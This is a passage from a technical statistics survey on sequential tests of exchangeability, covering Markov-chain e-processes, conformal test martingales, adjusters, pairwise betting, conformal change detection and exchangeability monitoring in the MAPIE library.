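In simulations with two IID coins, Ramdas and colleagues found that $R_t$ decayed from the start at roughly the rate $1/t$. With data from first-order Markov chains, $\ln R_t$ soon followed the straight line that the growth theorem predicts.

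They also tried a source whose dependence fades. The probability that a flip repeats the previous one is $\frac12+\delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ shrinks so slowly that the probability is still about 0.556 at flip 10,000. In the long run all the frequencies match those of a fair coin, and the growth rate is zero. $R_t$ still tends to infinity, but much more slowly than exponentially. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient for detection but not necessary. In a comparison run, the flips were independent and the probability of heads was $\frac12+\delta_t$. This stream is not exchangeable either, but $R_t$ provided no evidence against exchangeability.

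The test can also detect a single change of coin. In one simulation, the probability of heads was 0.1 for 5,000 flips and then 0.4 for 5,000 more. Although all the flips were independent, the combined data contain a pattern that a test based on Markov chains can detect. Heads make up about 34% of the flips that follow heads and 22% of those that follow tails, because a head is more likely to come from the second half, where the next flip is also more likely to be heads. $R_t$ decayed during the first half and rose steeply after the change. The p-value, which is 1 divided by the highest value of $R_t$ so far, fell below $10^{-20}$.

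If the second coin continued forever, $R_t$ would eventually return to 0, because the first 5,000 flips would make up a vanishing share of the data. A test that stops when $R_t$ first reaches $1/\alpha$ would still reject, but a tester who looked only at the final value would find no evidence. Adjusters can preserve most of the earlier evidence. If the source instead kept switching between the two coins every 5,000 flips, $R_t$ would tend to infinity.

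The one real data set in the paper records whether it rained in North London on each of 4,404 days from January 2007 to January 2019. It rained on 59% of them. $R_t$ became large enough to reject exchangeability at any of the usual significance levels. Wet days tending to follow wet days, or a chance of rain that changes with the season, could each produce this result, so it does not identify the cause.

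### A pattern it misses, and other numerators

The test fails to detect the pattern in 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …. The last two flips determine the next one, but the last flip alone doesn't help predict it, because 0 and 1 are equally common after a 0 and also after a 1. So no first-order chain fits better than a fair coin in the long run. $R_t$ is about 0.19 after eight flips and tends to 0.

A numerator that conditions on the last two flips fixes this. It applies the same prediction rule separately after 00, 01, 10 and 11. If it assigns probability one half to each of the first two flips, the ratio passes 20 at the thirteenth flip. However, it loses more against simpler alternatives. A mixture of order $k$ estimates $2^k$ probabilities and loses a factor that grows like $t^{2^{k-1}}$, which is $t^2$ for $k=2$ and $t^4$ for $k=3$.

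The tester does not have to choose the order in advance. If $E_t^k$ is the e-process for chains of order $k$, then

$$E_t=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}E_t^k$$

is also an e-process, because the weights add up to 1. If any one term tends to infinity, the sum does too. The second-order term has weight 0.15, so including all the other orders costs a factor of at most 6.6 against a second-order chain. To keep the computation finite, the tester can include only the first $t$ terms at time $t$. Exceptions such as 0, 0, 1, 1, … are rare in a precise sense: apart from special combinations of transition probabilities, the original $R_t$ already detects higher-order chains whose long-run frequencies are fixed.

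Any method that chooses a probability for heads before each flip, using only past flips, can replace the Markov chains in the numerator. The numerator is then the product of the probabilities given to the outcomes that occur. This product is the likelihood of some law on sequences, so the same validity proof applies, even if the method is a complicated machine-learning model updated after every flip. To detect a change of coin, the tester can average e-processes whose numerators restart their estimate of the bias at flip 2, 4, 8 and so on. Whether such a numerator has power depends on how well it predicts, and there may be no theorem that guarantees power for an arbitrary learning method.

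### Ville's theorem for a set of laws

In his 1939 thesis, Jean Ville proved that an event has probability zero under a fair coin if and only if some test martingale for that coin tends to infinity whenever the event occurs. Similarly, the growth theorem shows that $R_t$ tends to infinity on every sequence in which $p_{1|0}$ and $p_{1|1}$ exist and differ, and the set of these sequences has probability zero under every exchangeable law. Ramdas and colleagues left open whether Ville's theorem has a general version for sets of laws.

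The same researchers found one soon afterwards. Ruf, Larsson and colleagues (2022), in *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes*, first show that it is not enough for an event to have probability zero under every law in the null. Their counterexample uses the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that averages of IID draws do not converge. The averages do converge if we truncate the draws, replacing any above $a$ by $a$ and any below $-a$ by $-a$. If the null contains these truncated laws for all $a$, divergence of the averages has probability zero under each of them. But when $a$ is large, truncation is unlikely to change any draw before the test stops. A test that is certain to reject when the averages diverge will therefore reject some of the truncated laws with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

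The right condition concerns tests that work in finite time. For an event $A$, consider every stopping time $\tau$ that is certain to stop if $A$ occurs, and take its highest probability of stopping under the null. The *inverse capital measure* $\nu(A)$ is the infimum of these probabilities:

$$\nu(A)=\inf_{\tau:\,A\subseteq\{\tau<\infty\}}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}Q(\tau<\infty).$$

Ruf and colleagues prove that $\nu(A)=0$ if and only if some e-process tends to infinity whenever $A$ occurs. If $\nu(A)=0$, then for every $n$ there is a test that is certain to reject on $A$ and has a false-alarm probability of at most $2^{-n}$. Let $E_t$ be the number of these tests that have rejected by time $t$. Its expected value at any stopping time is at most $\frac12+\frac14+\dots=1$, so it is an e-process, and it tends to infinity on $A$. Conversely, if an e-process tends to infinity on $A$, the test that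 rejects when the e-process reaches $1/\alpha$ is certain to reject on $A$. This test has a false-alarm probability of at most $\alpha$, and we can make $\alpha$ as small as we like, so $\nu(A)=0$.

For a single law, $\nu(A)$ is the probability of $A$, and a martingale is enough, as in Ville's theorem. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a survey of the field, notes that the version for sets of laws requires e-processes. Ruf, Larsson, Koolen and Ramdas give an example other than exchangeability where e-processes are needed. They consider a null under which the strong law of large numbers holds in a suitably uniform way. They construct an e-process for this null that tends to infinity whenever the averages of the data fail to converge, and prove that no nonnegative supermartingale for the null can do the same.

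## Conformal test martingales and checking the assumption behind conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk's way of testing exchangeability, which dates from 2003, is to bet on ranks instead of on the observations themselves. It uses the scores of conformal prediction, which are larger the worse a data point fits. When observation $t$ arrives with score $s_t$, its *conformal p-value* is

$$p_t=\frac{\#\{i\le t:s_i>s_t\}+U_t\,\#\{i\le t:s_i=s_t\}}{t},$$

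where $U_t$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. An unusually large score gives a p-value near 0. For coin flips, the flip itself can serve as the score. If $k$ of the first $t$ flips are heads, the p-value of the latest flip is uniform between 0 and $k/t$ if it is a head, and between $k/t$ and 1 if it is a tail.

If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. To see why, suppose we know the first $t$ scores but not their order. Each is equally likely to be the latest, so $p_t$ is uniform, and this stays true if we also know all the data after time $t$. The later p-values depend only on these unordered scores, the later data and fresh random numbers, so they are independent of $p_t$.

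The p-values therefore have the same distribution under every exchangeable law, and a gambler can bet against that distribution. Before seeing each p-value $p_t$, the gambler chooses a nonnegative function $f$, which may depend on earlier p-values and must average 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. The gambler's wealth is then multiplied by $f(p_t)$. This wealth, tracked over time, is a *conformal test martingale*.

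One common strategy, the Simple Jumper, divides the wealth among bets of the form $1+\varepsilon(p-\frac12)$, with $\varepsilon$ between $-1$ and 1, and moves a little of it between them at each step. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) explains in *Betting on Moments* that these linear bets detect only shifts in the mean of the p-values. If the p-values pile up equally near 0 and 1, the strategy gains nothing on average. Hallberg Szabadváry replaces the linear bets with higher-degree polynomials, which also respond to changes in variance or skewness.

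### Why the gambler must not watch the flips

A conformal test martingale is not subject to the powerlessness theorem because it is a martingale only in the filtration of the p-values, which is coarser than the data filtration. For example, suppose a fair coin is flipped twice and the gambler always uses the bet $\frac12+p$, which gains when $p>\frac12$. The first p-value is uniform whichever way the coin lands, so it gives no information about the first flip, and the second bet is fair to anyone who knows only that p-value.

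The bet is not fair to someone who saw the first flip. After a head, the second p-value is uniform between 0 and 1 if the second flip is a head, and between $\frac12$ and 1 if it is a tail. The p-value then averages 0.625, so the bet multiplies wealth by 1.125 on average. After a tail, the average factor is 0.875. In the data filtration, a bet must not be favourable after any history of flips, whereas here the favourable and unfavourable histories only have to cancel.

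The drawback is that an observer who uses the flips to decide when to stop can undo the cancellation. If the observer stops after an initial tail and continues after an initial head, the average final wealth is $\frac12\times1+\frac12\times1.125=1.0625$, above the limit of 1.

Choe and Ramdas (2026), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, measured the effect over longer runs. They flipped a coin with a 0.3 chance of heads until five tails came up in a row, and repeated this 10,000 times. The average wealth of a conformal test martingale when the flipping stopped was 1.39, although the null was true. The e-process $R_t$, which is valid in the data filtration, averaged 0.25. Runs that have not yet stopped tend to contain more heads than usual, which makes the next bet on a large p-value favourable in those runs.

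This does not affect the false-alarm rate. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is still at most 5%, so a tester who rejects only at that threshold may look at the raw data freely. But the wealth at an arbitrary stopping time is no longer a valid e-value, and the tester cannot simply average it with an e-process.

### Adjusters

Choe and Ramdas repair this with an *adjuster*, an increasing function $A$ that satisfies

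$$\int_1^\infty\frac{A(x)}{x^2}\,dx\le1.$$

The tester applies $A$ to the highest wealth so far. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $x$ is at most $1/x$. This bound does not involve stopping times, so it holds in every filtration. It implies that the expected value of $A$ at the highest wealth ever reached is at most the integral above, and therefore at most 1. The highest wealth up to any stopping time cannot exceed the highest wealth ever reached, so the adjusted process is an e-process in the data filtration.

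Their default choice is

$$A(x)=\frac{x-1-\ln x}{(\ln x)^2}.$$

The adjustment turns a peak of 20 into 1.8, a peak of 1,000 into 21 and a peak of 10,000 into 118. It divides a large peak $x$ by about $(\ln x)^2$, so evidence that grows without limit still does so after adjustment. But the wealth must reach about 950 for the adjusted value to reach 20. In the experiment with five zeros, the adjusted martingale averaged 0.60.

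Choe and Ramdas also prove a partial converse. Any increasing function of the highest wealth that gives a valid e-process for every null and every filtration must satisfy the integral condition. A method that uses other information, or that suits only one problem, might lose less wealth.

The adjusted process never falls because it depends on the highest wealth so far. The adjustment therefore preserves past evidence, even for a process that was already valid in the data filtration, such as $R_t$ after a single change of coin.

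Some nulls, such as exchangeability, have a powerful test martingale in a coarser filtration but none in the data filtration. This cannot happen with e-processes, because an adjuster turns a consistent e-process in any coarser filtration into a consistent e-process in the data filtration.

### Averaging two tests

Once both processes are valid in the data filtration, their average is also an e-process. Choe and Ramdas average $R_t$ with an adjusted Simple Jumper because the two have different strengths. On a Markov chain with probability 0.5 of heads after tails and 0.4 after heads, $R_t$ grew over 2,500 flips, while the Simple Jumper did not. The average was about half of $R_t$.

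A second simulation switched from a fair coin to one with a 0.2 probability of heads after 500 flips, then switched back 100 flips later. The conformal wealth rose to about $10^4$ and then declined. The average reached about $10^2$ and did not then decline. $R_t$ stayed small throughout, although it had detected a switch from a 0.1 to a 0.4 probability of heads in the earlier simulation by Ramdas and colleagues.

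The formula for the growth of $R_t$ explains both results. At the end of the 100 unusual flips, heads typically make up 48% of the flips after heads and 43% of those after tails. Over 600 flips, the best Markov chain therefore fits only about twice as well as the best coin, while mixing over all chains divides $R_t$ by several hundred. In the earlier simulation, the shares were 34% and 22% over 10,000 flips. The best chain then fits about $10^{30}$ times as well as the best coin, and mixing divides $R_t$ by less than $10^4$. The conformal test needs less data because it compares each new flip with the record so far. During the unusual period, roughly 80% of its p-values are above 0.5.

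Choe and Ramdas also tested whether days of high volatility in financial markets occur at random. They counted a trading day from 2019 to 2023 as volatile if the price moved more than it had on 80% of days in 2018. For the S&P 500 index and Nike shares, $R_t$ grew faster around March 2020, when volatile days clustered. In the first half of 2022, $R_t$ fell while the adjusted conformal martingale grew, which suggests a change in how often volatile days occurred. The average of the two gave evidence in both periods.

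### Data with many possible values

$R_t$ requires reducing prices to a yes-or-no series because its denominator works only when the data have few possible values. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2022), in *Conformal testing*, point out that $R_t$ is useless for real-valued data. Suppose that all $t$ observations are different. The null includes the law that draws each observation afresh from those $t$ values, with probability $1/t$ each. The data have positive probability under this law but probability zero under any alternative with a density. The ratio is therefore 0, and betting this way does worse than not betting at all. Conformal p-values need only scores that can be ranked, so they work for images, text or pairs of inputs and labels.

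The greater generality need not reduce power on coin flips. Vovk and colleagues designed a conformal test martingale, which they call Bayes–Kelly, for a Markov chain with known transition probabilities. It treats the flips as hidden, computes the density of the next p-value under the chain given the p-values so far, and uses that density as its bet.

When about half of the flips are heads, a p-value below $\frac12$ almost always means a head, so the p-values carry information about the flips. If the chain repeats the last flip with probability 0.6, a simplified version of the gambler multiplies wealth by 1.2 when the new p-value is in the same half of the interval as the last one, and by 0.8 otherwise.

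Over 10,000 flips of this chain, $R_t$ reached about $10^{90}$, and with a repeat probability of 0.9 it reached about $10^{1660}$. The Bayes–Kelly martingale gave similar results, while the Simple Jumper did poorly. The comparison favours Bayes–Kelly because it uses the true transition probabilities, while $R_t$ has to allow for all possible ones. Vovk and colleagues note that one could average their martingales over a grid of chains to remove this advantage.

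### Betting on the order within a pair

Saha and Ramdas found a simpler game for general data. The gambler learns the next two observations without their order and bets on which came first. Under exchangeability, both orders have probability one half, whatever the past, so for this bet too the null hypothesis reduces to a single distribution. The gambler sets the odds using a model of the alternative fitted to past data. Suppose that a Markov chain repeats its last flip with probability 0.8, that the last flip was a head, and that the next pair contains one head and one tail. The head then comes first with probability 0.8, so the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.6 if the head comes first and by 0.4 if the tail does.

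The wealth is a test martingale in a filtration that adds observations two at a time. The gambler may look at all the raw data up to the last complete pair, but may stop only at even times. For many users this is less restrictive than having to ignore the data.

Saha and Ramdas prove that the test is consistent against first-order Markov chains whose transition probabilities are neither 0 nor 1. For real-valued data, they prove consistency for Gaussian sequences in which each value is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus noise. They also applied the test to four years of hourly measurements of six air pollutants in Beijing, and it rejected exchangeability for all six.

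Pairwise betting discards much of the evidence in coin flips. In the chain that repeats with probability 0.8, only a fifth of the pairs contain both a head and a tail, and the gambler cannot bet on the others. The wealth grows by 0.019 nats per flip, a tenth of the rate of $R_t$. In the four Markov examples that Saha and Ramdas simulated, $R_t$ did better than pairwise betting, and pairwise betting did better than the Simple Jumper in three of them.

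Pairwise betting also cannot detect some changes. If independent flips switch from one coin to another between two pairs, both orders remain equally likely within every pair, so no strategy that bets on these orders can profit from the switch.

### How quickly conformal tests detect a change

In 2023, Saha and Ramdas noted that nobody had proved a conformal test consistent against any class of alternatives. Such results now exist for changes in distribution. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, study independent observations whose distribution changes once, after an unknown time $T$.

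They first show that an ordinary conformal test martingale can be very slow to detect a change. In one of their examples, wealth shrinks by about 4% per observation before the change, and the gambler has to win it all back afterwards. If the change comes at a large time $T$ and there has been no alarm by then, the delay is almost certain to be at least about 9% of $T$. For a change after 10,000 observations, that is a delay of at least about 900 more.

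Their remedy is to start a new martingale at every time step, with initial stakes that add up to 1. The one that starts just after the change has no losses to recover. Its stake is only about $1/(T\ln^2T)$, but exponential growth makes up for this quickly, and the delay is about

$$\frac{\ln T}{D},$$

where $D$ is the relative entropy of the new distribution from the old. To achieve this without knowing either distribution, the method also learns from recent p-values which ranks have become more common. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, for late changes, no test with the same false-alarm guarantee can improve on the leading term. If the mean of a standard normal distribution shifts by 1.2 after 10,000 observations, this term is about 13 observations. In simulations of this shift with a fixed score, restarting cut the median delay by a factor of up to about 350.

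The theorem requires $T$ to grow, because no valid test is consistent against every change at a fixed time. The results also assume independent observations before and after the change, so they do not cover Markov chains.

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, give finite-sample results on power and delay for betting strategies based on a histogram of past p-values. They also lower the rejection threshold. Since conformal p-values have a known distribution under exchangeability, a tester can simulate many null sequences, record the highest wealth in each, and set the threshold from these maxima. Unlike the threshold $1/\alpha$, this one requires a fixed end to the monitoring.

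### What an alarm means for conformal prediction

A 95% prediction set that uses all past scores misses the true value when the conformal p-value is at most 0.05 (this is exact if the set uses the same random tie-breaking). Coverage therefore depends only on how many p-values are at most 0.05, but a conformal test can reject for any departure from independent, uniform p-values. If a model's errors shrink over time, the p-values shift towards 1. The test will eventually and correctly reject, but the prediction sets will cover the true value more than 95% of the time. *WATCH* (2025), a paper on monitoring deployed AI systems, likewise notes that standard conformal tests can raise unnecessary alarms when a shift is mild or benign.

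Data may fail to be exchangeable even if the test raises no alarm. The departure from exchangeability may be too small or too recent to detect, or of a kind that the bets do not exploit. A conformal test can detect only departures that change the joint distribution of its scores.

MAPIE, a Python library for conformal prediction, now includes several of these tests. According to its *Exchangeability Testing* page, the online tests use either the Simple Jumper or a plug-in martingale, which bets with an estimate of the density of past p-values. MAPIE also has permutation tests for fixed data sets. By default, `is_exchangeable` gives no result for the first 100 observations, and "True" means only that the test has not rejected exchangeability so far. The documentation recommends combining several tests. Users must also keep the data in their original order, because shuffling removes the evidence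 against exchangeability.

MAPIE offers a separate risk monitor for users who care more about harm than about exchangeability. It sets a limit by adding a tolerance to an upper confidence bound for the error rate on reference data. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound for the error rate on new data exceeds that limit.

The guarantee depends on how the p-values are computed. MAPIE's documented formula randomises only ties. Without ties, its p-values average slightly more than $\frac12$ under exchangeability, for example 0.55 with nine past scores. A bet on large p-values is then slightly favourable, so Ville's inequality does not apply exactly, although the discrepancy shrinks as data accumulate. Another software guide, *Exchangeability Martingales*, warns against assuming that the guarantee holds when every new score is compared with the same fixed calibration set. If the scores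 in that set happen to be low, all later p-values tend to be low too, and the gambler can profit even though nothing has changed.

Monitoring can also fail because the scores are not exchangeable even when the environment is stable. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasting systems that predict the next 96 values of a series and correct themselves as the true values arrive. The monitor applied a conformal test to the same forecast errors that guided the corrections. On five public data streams, including electricity use, traffic and weather, it raised at least one alarm in each of the 135 runs without injected errors.

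One cause is that forecasts issued one step apart share 95 of their 96 target values, so their scores are strongly correlated. Han and colleagues isolated this effect in a simulation with a correct, fixed model. The wealth crossed the 5% threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when every forecast had fresh noise, and in 58 or 59 when overlapping forecasts shared their noise. Using only forecasts issued 96 steps apart restored the guarantee for the fixed model, but no theorem extends it to a model that keeps learning.

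These alarms correctly reject exchangeability of the scores, but they do not show that the environment has changed. Self-correction can also hide a real change. In the experiments of Han and colleagues, the adapting system adjusted to a sustained shift within 96 steps, so its errors soon looked normal again. The errors of the original, frozen model stayed high, which gave a monitor a clearer signal.
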